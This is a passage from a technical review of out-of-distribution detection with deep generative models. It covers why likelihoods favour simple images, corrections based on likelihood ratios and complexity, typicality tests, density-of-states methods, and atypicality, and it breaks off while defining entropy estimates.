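Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found the same ordering within the CIFAR-10 test set alone. Models assigned higher density to smooth, uncluttered photographs than to busy ones, and independently trained models of different kinds largely agreed on the order. The rank correlation between density and JPEG compressibility was 0.90 for a PixelCNN variant and 0.76 for a diffusion model. They then retrained Glow on only the image that the original model had ranked as least dense. The retrained model's ranking of the test set still had a correlation of at least 0.84 with the original's.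 For iGPT, an autoregressive model, the figure was at least 0.94.

That experiment matters when P is only partly known. If one busy photograph yields nearly the same ranking as the full training set, the ranking can hold very little information about P, and a user who obtains a supplier's density model has learnt less about P than it seems. DINOv2, a network that learns image features without labels, was the exception, with a ranking almost unrelated to those of the generative models. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10 images, which makes them very different from the images DINOv2 learnt from.

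The pattern extends beyond photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that recordings of brain activity receive higher likelihoods as resampling smooths them, and that segments with flat channels also score high. A hospital would want an alarm for those segments, since a flat channel may mean a loose electrode.

### Density depends on the coordinates

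Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the procedure would be unsound even with an exact model of P. Their argument starts from the rule for changing variables. If z = f(x) is an invertible recoding, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so density falls where the recoding spreads points apart and rises where it crowds them together.

If a number x is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere, so no value looks stranger than any other. Suppose we record z = x² instead. The derivative of x² is 2x, so the density of z is 1/(2x), which is 50 at x = 0.01 and 0.5 at x = 1. A detector that flags the least dense 5% then flags every x above 0.95. If we record the square root of x, the density is 2√x and the same detector flags every x below 0.05. The flagged values change even though the objects and their probabilities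 are the same in all three cases.

This applies beyond toy cases. Le Lan and Dinh prove that if P has positive density on a convex space, then for any continuous function that stays above a fixed positive level, some recoding gives each point the density that function assigns it. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They also give an example with ordinary pixel values, where nearly all pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. A viewer would call the white pixels anomalous, but they have the same density as the black ones because the black pixels are spread over a thousand times the volume.

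This is a decisive objection to the idea that low density in itself means "anomalous". It only partly explains the SVHN result, because it leaves open why pixel coordinates should give higher density to simple images in particular. Zhang and colleagues also object that an input outside the support of P has zero density in any coordinates. Recoding can reorder only the points that P could produce, and one would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even in infinitely many draws.

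Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, and that intuitions about which regions overlap are unreliable in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues themselves call disjoint supports an untestable assumption. Much of the dispute over the paradox depends on this assumption, because if the supports are disjoint, a correct model would give house numbers zero density, so the model must be wrong.

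A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

### Small errors in small regions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the misleading densities to estimation error. One objection is that models trained on CIFAR-10 generate plausible CIFAR-10 images and never house numbers, which suggests that they fit P rather well. The researchers respond with a worked example.

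Suppose P is uniform over a million possible inputs, and Q is uniform over 10,000 others. A model assigns 99% of its probability to P's inputs and 1% to Q's, spread evenly within each group. Each familiar input, from P, then has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and each foreign input, from Q, has probability 10⁻⁶. Every foreign input is more likely than any familiar one, yet only about one in a hundred of the model's samples is foreign. Compared with a model that matches P exactly, the average log-likelihood of familiar inputs falls from −13.8155 to −13.8255, which a developer could easily overlook. If Q has only 100 members, moving a ten-thousandth of the probability to them is enough to make them more likely than the familiar inputs, and the average falls by only 0.0001.

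The example works only if Q occupies far less space than P. This is plausible for smooth images, because far more combinations of pixel values give a textured pattern than a flat one. For a real model to make house numbers 2³³⁰⁰ times as dense as CIFAR-10 images and still give them less total probability, the house numbers must fill a volume smaller by more than that factor. In 3,072 dimensions, slightly more than halving the extent along each dimension shrinks the volume by that much.

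Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent such errors because it heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to real training images but barely penalizes it for placing some elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN variant to lower the density of specified OOD images as well, and its likelihood on familiar images did not fall. So equally good models without the fault exist, but ordinary training does not find them, and this method needs examples of Q to do so.

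A better fit does not reliably improve detection, though. In another experiment, the researchers treated a published Glow model as the true P, so they knew its density exactly, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 images drawn from it. The second model was a clearly worse fit to P (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but slightly better at detecting photographs of celebrities' faces (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). Li and colleagues improved detection by deliberately degrading a density model of a classifier's features.

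### What flows learn about pixels

An account based on small volumes shows how the paradox is possible but not why models put the misplaced density on house numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside flows for the reason. Each layer of such a flow leaves one part of the image unchanged and transforms the rest:

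y = (x_change + t) · exp(s)

A small network computes s and t from the unchanged part. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the volume term, so training favors large s. But large s also inflates the output, which lowers p_Z unless −t closely predicts the pixels in x_change. The likelihood is therefore high whenever a layer can predict those pixels from the unchanged part.

In many flows, the hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern. A pixel surrounded by black is usually black, whether the image shows a shoe or a seven. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of digits as well as those of clothing, and that s was especially large in plain backgrounds. When they hid the top or bottom half of the image instead, later layers still reconstructed half a digit almost perfectly, even though clothing images could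 not have taught the flow to do this. The first layer had encoded one half of the image in the other, and the next layer decoded it.

Two experiments support this explanation. Narrowing the small networks so that they could pass on less detail improved the detection of digits. Training a flow to separate two collections also worked, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

That mechanism is specific to flows, but other kinds of model behave similarly. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) mapped how much each pixel contributed to the likelihood under an autoregressive model and found that the empty background dominated the total. In their experiment with images of clothing and digits, the proportion of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. In most image models, most of the likelihood probably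 comes from predicting each pixel from its surroundings, which is easy in any simple picture.

### High density on thin sheets

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) connects small volume to intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data vary locally. A circle drawn on paper has an intrinsic dimension of one, although each of its points has two coordinates. Simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones.

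They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The familiar cloud is a sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The foreign cloud is a thread, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it carries only a small share δ of the probability. The thread is denser at its centre than the sheet when ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.0001, the thread is about ten times as dense, although the model draws from it only once in 10,000 samples. This also explains why the paradox occurs with foreign data of lower dimension but not higher. A model that assigned high density to foreign data of higher dimension would also have to assign it a lot of probability, and would then generate it.

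The proposed detector uses two thresholds. It flags an input if the density is low, or if the density is high but the local dimension of the model at that point is low. For a flow, one can estimate this dimension from the matrix ∂x/∂z by counting the directions in which a small change in z moves the image noticeably. The cut-off for "noticeably" is chosen by comparing these estimates with those of a simpler method on training data, so a user with only the model's weights cannot set it this way.

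The results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN support the explanation, because AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.936 with a flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 with a diffusion model. However, these figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. The method uses two thresholds, and Kamkari and colleagues compute AUROC from the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieves at each false-alarm rate. A user without OOD examples could not know which pair that is.

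They also object to blaming estimation error. Their flow trained on clothing gave its own generated images lower density than handwritten digits. The model is by definition the exact distribution of the images it generates, so poor fit cannot explain this result. The result shows that density can fail to flag foreign images even when the model is perfect, but not that CIFAR-10's own distribution puts any density on house numbers. The geometric account is also compatible with the model being wrong on a region of small volume. Both groups hold that the model gives foreign images high density and almost no probability, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. Kamkari and colleagues call their work complementary to the findings about flows, which seems right, since geometry explains how such regions can exist and pixel prediction explains which images fall in them.

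Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) offered another explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*: typical draws from a distribution need not lie where its density is highest.

### Dividing by a background model

If density alone is the likelihood ratio for a uniform Q, one repair is to choose a better Q. Ren and colleagues assume that every input combines a background, such as black pixels, with a meaningful part, and that the two are independent. They train one model p̂ on the reference sample and a second model p̂₀ on a damaged copy of it. With the sign that makes higher scores more foreign, their score is

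S(x) = log p̂₀(x) − log p̂(x)

They damage the copy by replacing values at random, and the chance of replacing each value usually worked best between 0.1 and 0.2. This destroys shapes but keeps overall statistics. If both models describe the background equally well, the background's contribution cancels.

The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for detecting digits with a model of clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.93 for detecting house numbers with a model of CIFAR-10. A harder test used fragments of bacterial DNA, with classes discovered before 2011 as in-distribution and classes discovered after 2016 as out-of-distribution. Plain likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.626, partly because it varied with the proportion of the bases G and C in a fragment. The ratio raised this to 0.755.

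The method needs the reference sample both to fit a model and to make damaged copies, so someone who has only a finished model can't use it. It also uses knowledge of Q, because the researchers chose the damage rate using other OOD data: pictures of letters for the clothing model, greyscale photographs for CIFAR-10, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA. They report that simulated OOD data can be used instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ratio works because both models make the same estimation error, which cancels.

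### Subtracting complexity

Serrà and colleagues replace the background model by an ordinary lossless image compressor. Let L(x) be the size of the compressed file in bits per dimension, and express the log-likelihood in the same units. The score is

S(x) = −log₂ p̂(x) − L(x)

A compressor that stores x in n bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. S is therefore also a log-likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general model of all images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.0. The model alone ranks the house number as more familiar. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives scores of −1.1 for the photograph and 0.4 for the house number, which correctly ranks the photograph as more familiar.

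This repair needs no second training run and no OOD examples, but it does need a compressor suited to the type of data, and it assumes that the compressor handles foreign inputs well. Zero is a possible threshold that needs no reference sample, since a score above zero means the compressor describes the input better than the model does. Serrà and colleagues mention this rule but do not evaluate it. Zero is not a safe default, because a better compressor would raise every score.

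With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped much less when the out-of-distribution images were about as complex as the in-distribution ones. For CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, it raised the AUROC of a PixelCNN variant only from 0.526 to 0.535.

For each training set, Kamkari and colleagues compared these repairs on a single flow. They included dataset pairs on which plain likelihood already works. The table gives the AUROCs.

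| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN foreign | Trained on CIFAR-10, faces foreign | Trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 foreign | Trained on SVHN, faces foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Background ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Density and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

Both ratio methods do worse than plain likelihood on the easy pairs in the last two columns, which earlier comparisons often left out. The background ratio also does far worse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN than it did originally, with a different type of model. These methods seem to fit the well-known failures better than the general problem. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, no score in the table does well on faces. Lu and colleagues add that a Glow with a JPEG-based correction still ranked images almost exactly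 as a PixelCNN variant did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so the correction can change individual decisions without removing the bias toward simple images.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs inputs more strongly the less they resemble a stored bank of familiar examples. This makes unfamiliar inputs more complex, which lowers their likelihood. The method still worked when the flow received meaningless noise instead of the image. This suggests that most of the detection comes from the comparison with the bank, and that a user with a good bank may hardly need the flow.

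### Diffusion models since 2025

Many diffusion-based detectors don't use likelihood. They add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original, on the assumption that a model restores familiar inputs more accurately. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, point out that a model may restore unfamiliar inputs equally well or better, much as flows can predict the pixels of unfamiliar images well. They add a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are during denoising, and report an average AUROC about six percentage points above the strongest earlier methods.

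Averages can hide the kind of failure seen with faces, so *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (2026) also takes the lowest AUROC for each training set and reports the mean of these values. It runs all its main competitors in a shared set-up so that differences between the underlying networks do not determine the ranking.

Others compute likelihoods on a classifier's features instead of on pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted a diffusion model to the internal features of an image classifier. Its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.869, and 0.731 with the roles reversed. The first score is well above what pixel likelihoods achieved on the same task, but the classifier had learnt which differences between images matter from labelled data, which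 a density model of pixels is not trained on.

In some fields likelihood works as Bishop hoped. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) found that a diffusion model's log-likelihoods fell as molecular complexes became less like the training data, and that a separate prediction model made larger errors where the log-likelihoods were low. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) scored scientific inputs jointly with the predictions made from them, and the likelihood tracked the prediction error more closely as training went on. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the paradox as rare in tables of ordinary measurements, and criticizes earlier papers for never defining precisely when the paradox counts as a failure.

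A user can test for the problem without any OOD data by smoothing or flattening some held-out reference inputs and scoring them again. If the altered inputs receive higher density than the originals, the score is tracking simplicity, and the detector will not flag a blank scan or readings from a dead sensor.

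## Testing whether inputs are typical

The most probable sequence of 100 throws of the loaded die is 100 sixes, but nobody should expect to see it, because its probability is only about 10⁻³⁰. Any one sequence with exactly 50 sixes is far less probable, at about 10⁻⁶⁵, but there are about 10⁶⁴ such sequences, and together they have a total probability of 8%. The die's usual results depend on how many sequences share a given probability as well as on the probability itself.

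A detector that flags only improbable sequences would not flag 100 sixes in a row. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that detectors based on density scores fail to flag images of house numbers for the same reason. They proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or low.

### The typical set

For a distribution with density p and entropy H(p), the typical set for batches of size M and tolerance ε contains every batch x₁, …, x_M that satisfies

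| −(1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ) − H(p) | ≤ ε

The first term is the batch's average surprise. With ε = 0.17, a sequence of 100 throws of the loaded die meets the condition if it has 40 to 60 sixes, which happens about 96% of the time.

The *asymptotic equipartition property* is the theorem that the average surprise of independent draws converges to the entropy as the batch size M grows. The typical set therefore contains nearly all the probability when M is large enough, however small ε is. Its members have roughly equal probabilities, near e^(−M·H(p)), and the most probable sequence is usually not among them.

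The theorem is about long batches, but Nalisnick and colleagues point out that it can also apply to a single input whose log-density is a sum of many independent terms, one for each dimension. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so the theorem motivates typicality tests on single photographs but does not guarantee that they work.

### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions has as many dimensions as a small colour image has values. Its log-density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre, so the density is highest at the centre. Over many draws, ‖x‖²/2 averages 1,536 nats (the unit of surprise with natural logarithms), with a standard deviation of about 39. The log-density at the centre is therefore 1,536 nats, or about 39 standard deviations, above that of the average draw.

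Nearly all draws land in a thin shell about 55.4 (√3072) from the centre, give or take 2. *SCOPED* (2025) describes this shell as the set of points where −log p(x) equals the entropy, which makes it the typical set for a batch of one.

However, this criterion measures only the distance from the centre. A point with one coordinate at 55.4 and the other 3,071 at zero lies on the shell, so it passes. In a real draw, the largest coordinate hardly ever exceeds 5, and the chance that a given coordinate reaches 55.4 is around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹. A point with every coordinate equal to one also passes. If the coordinates were pixel values, that point would be a flat, slightly bright image, much like the inputs the criterion is meant to exclude.

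### The test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test for any model p̂ that supplies a log-likelihood. Before deployment, the user takes four steps:

1. Average −log p̂(x) over the training set, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M inputs, with replacement, from in-distribution data that the model was not trained on. (This resampling is known as a bootstrap.)
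3. For each batch, compute the average of −log p̂(x), subtract the reference entropy and take the absolute value.
4. Set the threshold at the value that 99% of these deviations do not exceed.

In use, the detector computes the same deviation for a new batch of M inputs and flags the whole batch if the deviation exceeds the threshold. Almost all the work happens in advance. The researchers drew 50 bootstrap batches from 5,000 held-out images and found that drawing more made little difference.

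A batch that passes the test may still be out-of-distribution, because the null hypothesis is that the batch is typical, and a small batch seldom provides enough evidence to reject it. The researchers say that tests for safety-critical uses should instead start from the hypothesis that the batch is atypical, and they suggest using auxiliary datasets to build such a test.

### Results on images

The table gives the share of foreign batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in assorted typefaces.

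| Model | Training data | Foreign data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

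The false-alarm rate was 1% for the CIFAR-10 model and at most 5% for the others. On the house numbers, where plain density fails badly, ten images are enough for detection. But in the last three rows, the detection rate ranges from near 0% to near 100% depending on the model, even though the training data and foreign data are the same. A user without foreign examples cannot tell which kind of model they have.

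The test did badly in two other cases. With the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at M = 150. Nalisnick and colleagues mistakenly attributed this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. As Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) point out in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, both are subsets of one larger collection but have no classes in common. The simpler explanation is that the model assigns similar likelihoods to both. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the CIFAR images as a whole deviated less from the reference entropy than held-out faces did, so no threshold could have separated them.

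The typicality test in effect compares two averages, and an ordinary t-test on the log-likelihoods did about equally well, flagging 44% of house-number pairs. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, show that the deviation is a special case of the maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of the distance between two samples, with the log-likelihood as the only feature compared. Results change with the feature used. A version based on gradients of the log-likelihood flagged every batch of ten NotMNIST letters under PixelCNN, while the typicality test flagged 1%. On handwritten digits under the same model, the gradient version flagged 27% and the typicality test flagged 100%.

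A flow's lists of numbers should resemble Gaussian draws, so one can check whether they lie near the shell. With the CIFAR-10 model, this check flagged only 19% of house-number batches at M = 10, which counts against the simplest reading of the Gaussian example. Much of the evidence is evidently in the volume term of the log-likelihood, which the check leaves out.

### Distributions that pass at any batch size

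As the batch size M grows, the average surprise of a batch from Q converges to E_Q[−log p̂(x)]. If that value equals the reference entropy, the deviation shrinks towards zero, so larger batches look more typical. Nalisnick and colleagues state the condition in terms of typical sets. Their test detects Q in the limit unless Q's typical set lies inside P's. If it does, a large batch from Q almost certainly falls in both sets.

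For the Gaussian, the narrow cloud from before, with half the standard deviation, has an average log-density 1,152 nats above that of real draws, so the test catches it easily. Shifting the cloud 48 units away from the centre lowers its average by 48²/2 = 1,152 nats, to match that of real draws. The shifted cloud's log-densities also vary less than those of real draws (a standard deviation of 26 nats against 39), so the test flags its batches even less often than batches of real draws.

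This problem gets worse as P becomes more varied. The logarithm of the typical set's size can be as large as M(H(p) + ε), so higher entropy allows a larger set with more room for other distributions. A model trained on a broad collection is therefore harder to protect this way than one trained on a narrow one, which may partly explain why the ImageNet model did worst on CIFAR-10.

### Several statistics for a single input

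A batch test doesn't show whether any one scan is foreign, and it can miss foreign inputs whose deviations from the typical likelihood cancel out. For example, under the Glow model of CIFAR-10, a house number at 2.4 bits per dimension and a busy foreign image at 4.5 would average about the same as familiar photographs, so the pair would pass.

Morningstar and colleagues prove a bound that shows why single inputs are hard. If a model q supplies the surprise and the reference value is P's true entropy, then for batches of M draws from P,

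Pr(batch lies outside the typical set) · ε² ≤ KL(p, q)² + Var_P[log q(x)] / M

where KL(p, q) is the average extra surprise from using q in place of p. Training by maximum likelihood reduces only the first term. The second fades in large batches but not at M = 1. For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with a perfect model, the first term is zero and the second is 1,536.

Density of states estimation takes its name from physics, where the density of states counts the configurations of a system that share some property, such as their energy. The method computes several statistics for each training input and fits a smooth curve to the frequencies of each statistic's values. The score of a new input is minus the sum of the log-frequencies of its values. A variant fits one boundary around the training values of all the statistics jointly, so it does not treat them as independent. Both versions need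 the whole distribution of every statistic, estimated from familiar inputs, but neither needs an entropy.

For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and the two terms that sum to it, which are the log-probability of the transformed list of numbers and the volume term. Suppose, with invented figures, that these terms are −4,000 and 9,000 for a familiar face and −5,000 and 10,000 for a foreign photograph. Both images have a log-likelihood of 5,000, so a test on the log-likelihood alone can't separate them, but a test on either term can. Morningstar and colleagues found this pattern in the model trained on faces. That model's failure came at least partly from adding up two informative numbers, though Nalisnick and colleagues had treated it as a fundamental limitation of these models' likelihoods.

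The table gives AUROCs for single inputs, all with Glow.

| Training data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
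| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 |

The second and last rows show that when foreign inputs have low density, a two-sided test, which also flags high-density inputs, adds false alarms without catching any more foreign inputs. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* reports a similar result for tables of measurements, where the typicality test did worse than plain likelihood on every aggregate measure. The test helped on one dataset, about yeast, where plain likelihood did worse than chance.

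Density of states estimation hardly improves on chance for CIFAR-100 or for upside-down photographs, which suggests that none of its three statistics captures what a picture shows. Adding useless statistics seems to do little harm, at least when the two datasets are easy to separate. When Morningstar and colleagues added 10,000 columns of random noise to the statistics for clothing and handwritten digits, the AUROC fell by about one percentage point from 0.998. The same noise could easily obscure a weaker signal.

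### Typicality in the features of other networks

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, suspected that the earlier methods failed because their models described pixels and not content. They drop the density model and compute statistics on features from three networks pre-trained on large image collections: CLIP, ViT-MSN and DINOv2. Around each reference input, in the space of features, they draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest reference neighbour. Around each new input, they draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new inputs. Four statistics follow:

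- *Precision* is whether the new input falls inside any reference ball.
- *Density* reflects how many reference balls it falls inside.
- *Recall* is the share of reference inputs inside the new input's own ball.
- *Coverage* is whether that ball contains any reference input at all.

One method compares one third of the familiar data with another third and fits a density to the results to estimate which values are usual. The test set combines the remaining third with foreign images.

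With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Forte raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 to 0.976. On SSB-Hard, a set of images chosen to be close to ImageNet, it reached 0.950, against 0.773 for the best method compared that used class labels. The features explain part of this gain, since Forte's three networks learnt about the content of pictures from enormous outside collections, but they may not explain all of it. In a test with artificial pictures of golden retrievers, a density fitted directly to CLIP features reached AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.81, while Forte reached 0.68 to 0.98, although it used two extra networks.

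An input's recall and coverage depend on which other inputs arrive at the same time, so they are not quite scores for single inputs. If a thousand foreign images arrive together, each has close foreign neighbours, so its ball is small and contains no reference inputs, and the detector can recognise it as foreign. A lone foreign image among familiar ones has no close neighbours. Its ball is large and may well contain reference inputs, so its coverage looks normal and the detector has to rely more on precision and density. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage make Forte a two-sample test, but reply that inputs in production are usually a mixture of familiar and foreign. This describes benchmarks fairly, because they contain many foreign images, but a hospital may see one foreign scan in a month.

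Forte also detects changes in appearance. It distinguished MRI scans in one research collection from those in another almost perfectly, and it detected drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes with an AUROC of 0.936. If a hospital's reference scans came from a different scanner, Forte could flag nearly every scan it checks.

### Tests for one input, or one region of it

Diffusion models allow a test that needs neither a likelihood nor an entropy. *SCOPED* and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) use the ratio between the gradient of the log-density and the curvature of the log-density. For the standard Gaussian, the squared length of the gradient is ‖x‖² and the curvature, summed over all directions, has size 3,072, so the two are equal only on the shell. For other distributions the ratio need not be one,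 but the 2026 paper reports that it stays consistent for familiar inputs and deviates for foreign ones. A user still needs familiar inputs to find the usual value. In the Gaussian case the ratio depends only on distance from the centre, so the point with one coordinate at 55.4 passes this test too.

Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues (2026), in *LACToS*, look for a foreign region inside an otherwise familiar image, such as a tumour in a CT scan or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. They divide the image into patches of about 25 similar neighbouring pixels and treat the pixels of a patch as independent draws, so that one image supplies many short batches. For each patch, the method works as follows:

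1. Add noise to the image several times, and let a diffusion model trained on normal images remove it.
2. Collect the values that the restored versions show within the patch, and fit a histogram to them.
3. Compare the average surprise of the patch's actual pixels under the histogram with the histogram's entropy.

Each patch has its own reference value, so a dark area can be normal in one part of a scan and suspicious in another. The independence assumption is doubtful because the method chooses the pixels in a patch for their similarity. Hong and colleagues still report that the method was more robust across medical images, faces and baggage than methods designed for factory defects.

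### Atypicality as a shorter description

With a fair coin, every sequence of 100 tosses has a surprise of exactly 100 bits, which is also the entropy of 100 tosses. The typicality test therefore passes every sequence, including 100 heads. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, start from this example. They call a sequence atypical if it takes fewer bits to describe on its own terms than with the best code for typical data:

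C_a(x) < C_t(x)

Here C_t(x) is the length of x, about −log₂ p(x) bits, in the code designed for P. C_a(x) is its length in a universal code, which adapts to patterns in the sequence. C_a(x) must include the bits for everything a decoder needs, such as a marker that the universal code is in use.

For coin tosses this gives an explicit rule. A sequence of l tosses with a share r of heads is atypical if

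D(r‖p) > (τ + (3/2) log₂ l) / l

where D(r‖p) is the number of bits per toss wasted by a code designed for a share p, and τ is essentially the cost of the marker. With a fair coin and τ = 10, a sequence of 100 tosses is atypical if it has at least 76 heads or at most 24. By their bound, a fair coin does this no more than about twice in a million sequences.

The term (3/2) log₂ l accounts for the bits needed to describe r and l. Leaving out the bits for the length l would make the test useless for finding atypical stretches in a long stream. The researchers prove that with (1/2) log₂ l instead, every toss of a fair coin would almost surely belong to some atypical stretch.

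Both code lengths are necessary. C_t alone misses the 100 heads. Comparing C_a with the entropy of P misses a different case: a coin that lands heads a third of the time and one that does so two thirds of the time have the same entropy, so their best codes are equally short. But using the first coin's code for the second coin wastes a third of a bit per toss, or 33 bits in 100 tosses, which is enough for the rule to flag it. (The typicality test separates these two coins as well, since it measures surprise with P's own probabilities.)

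The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues has the same form, with an image compressor as the universal code. The older theory adds an interpretation of the threshold τ, which reflects how rare the user expects atypical sequences to be.

When the user has only a sample from P, the code for typical data has to be trained on that sample and then frozen. Høst-Madsen and colleagues trained a code on sequences that mostly repeated the pattern 101 and tested it on sequences that mostly repeated 100. A code that kept adapting during the test soon encoded the new pattern in almost as few bits as the universal code, so the difference between their code lengths nearly vanished. When they froze the code after training, the change was obvious.

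They also located fragments of bacterial and HIV DNA inserted into human DNA, and a stretch of abnormal rhythm in a heartbeat recording. These are demonstrations on individual sequences, without error rates. A companion paper with the same main title, *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* (2017), extends the idea to real-valued signals. No universal code exists for such signals, so the paper uses codes based on particular families of models. Nalisnick and colleagues object that these codes require strong assumptions about the form of the data and would need drastic approximations to work with deep networks.

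### Is the choice of statistic arbitrary?

Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can disable the typicality test. Their recoding replaces the first coordinate of every input with the share of P's draws that fall below it, the second with the same share among draws that have that first coordinate, and so on. If P has positive density on a convex region, this recoding is invertible, but it makes P uniform on a cube. The density is then 1 everywhere and the entropy is 0, so every batch has a deviation of zero, as every sequence of fair coin flips does without recoding.

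So the test's success on house numbers depends on measuring surprise in pixel coordinates, and the definition of typicality gives no reason to prefer those coordinates. It also gives no reason to prefer the log-likelihood as the statistic, since one could learn the usual values of countless other functions of an input.

The usual reply is to accept this and use several statistics. Bergamin and colleagues combine the typicality test with Rao's score test of 1948, which measures how strongly new data would pull the model's parameters away from their fitted values. For each statistic they find the p-value, the share of held-out familiar inputs or batches with a higher value, and then apply Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms:

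X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the two statistics are independent and the data are familiar, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. P-values of 0.04 and 0.03, neither of which is strong evidence alone, combine to a p-value of about 0.009.

The Gaussian example shows when this helps. If the model's only adjustable parameter is its mean, the score statistic for a batch is ‖x₁ + … + x_M‖². A batch from the narrow cloud centred 48 units away passes the typicality test, but the score test flags it because its members are all shifted in the same direction, which makes their sum very long. A batch from a narrow cloud around the centre has a short sum, so it passes the score test, but the typicality test flags it. For a single input, though, both statistics depend only on ‖x‖, so they are far from independent, and the point with one coordinate at 55.4 has ordinary values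 on both.

A third statistic, the largest coordinate, would expose that point. But other distributions will always match P on every statistic used, because the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues covers combined scores too. Adding statistics also raises the overall false-alarm rate unless the user tightens every threshold. Ten independent tests that each flag 1% of familiar inputs together flag 9.6%. The user also has to estimate the usual values of all ten statistics from the same reference sample.

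## Estimating the reference entropy from a finite sample

The typicality test compares a batch's average surprise with the reference entropy, which nobody can compute exactly from a sample of P. The user has to estimate it, and a given error in the estimate distorts the test more as the batch gets larger.

### Three averages of surprise

When a fitted model p̂ stands in for P, "the entropy" can mean any of three numbers:

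- H(P), the entropy of P, is the average of −log p(x) over draws from P.
- H(p̂), the entropy of the model, is the average of −log p̂(x) over draws from the model.
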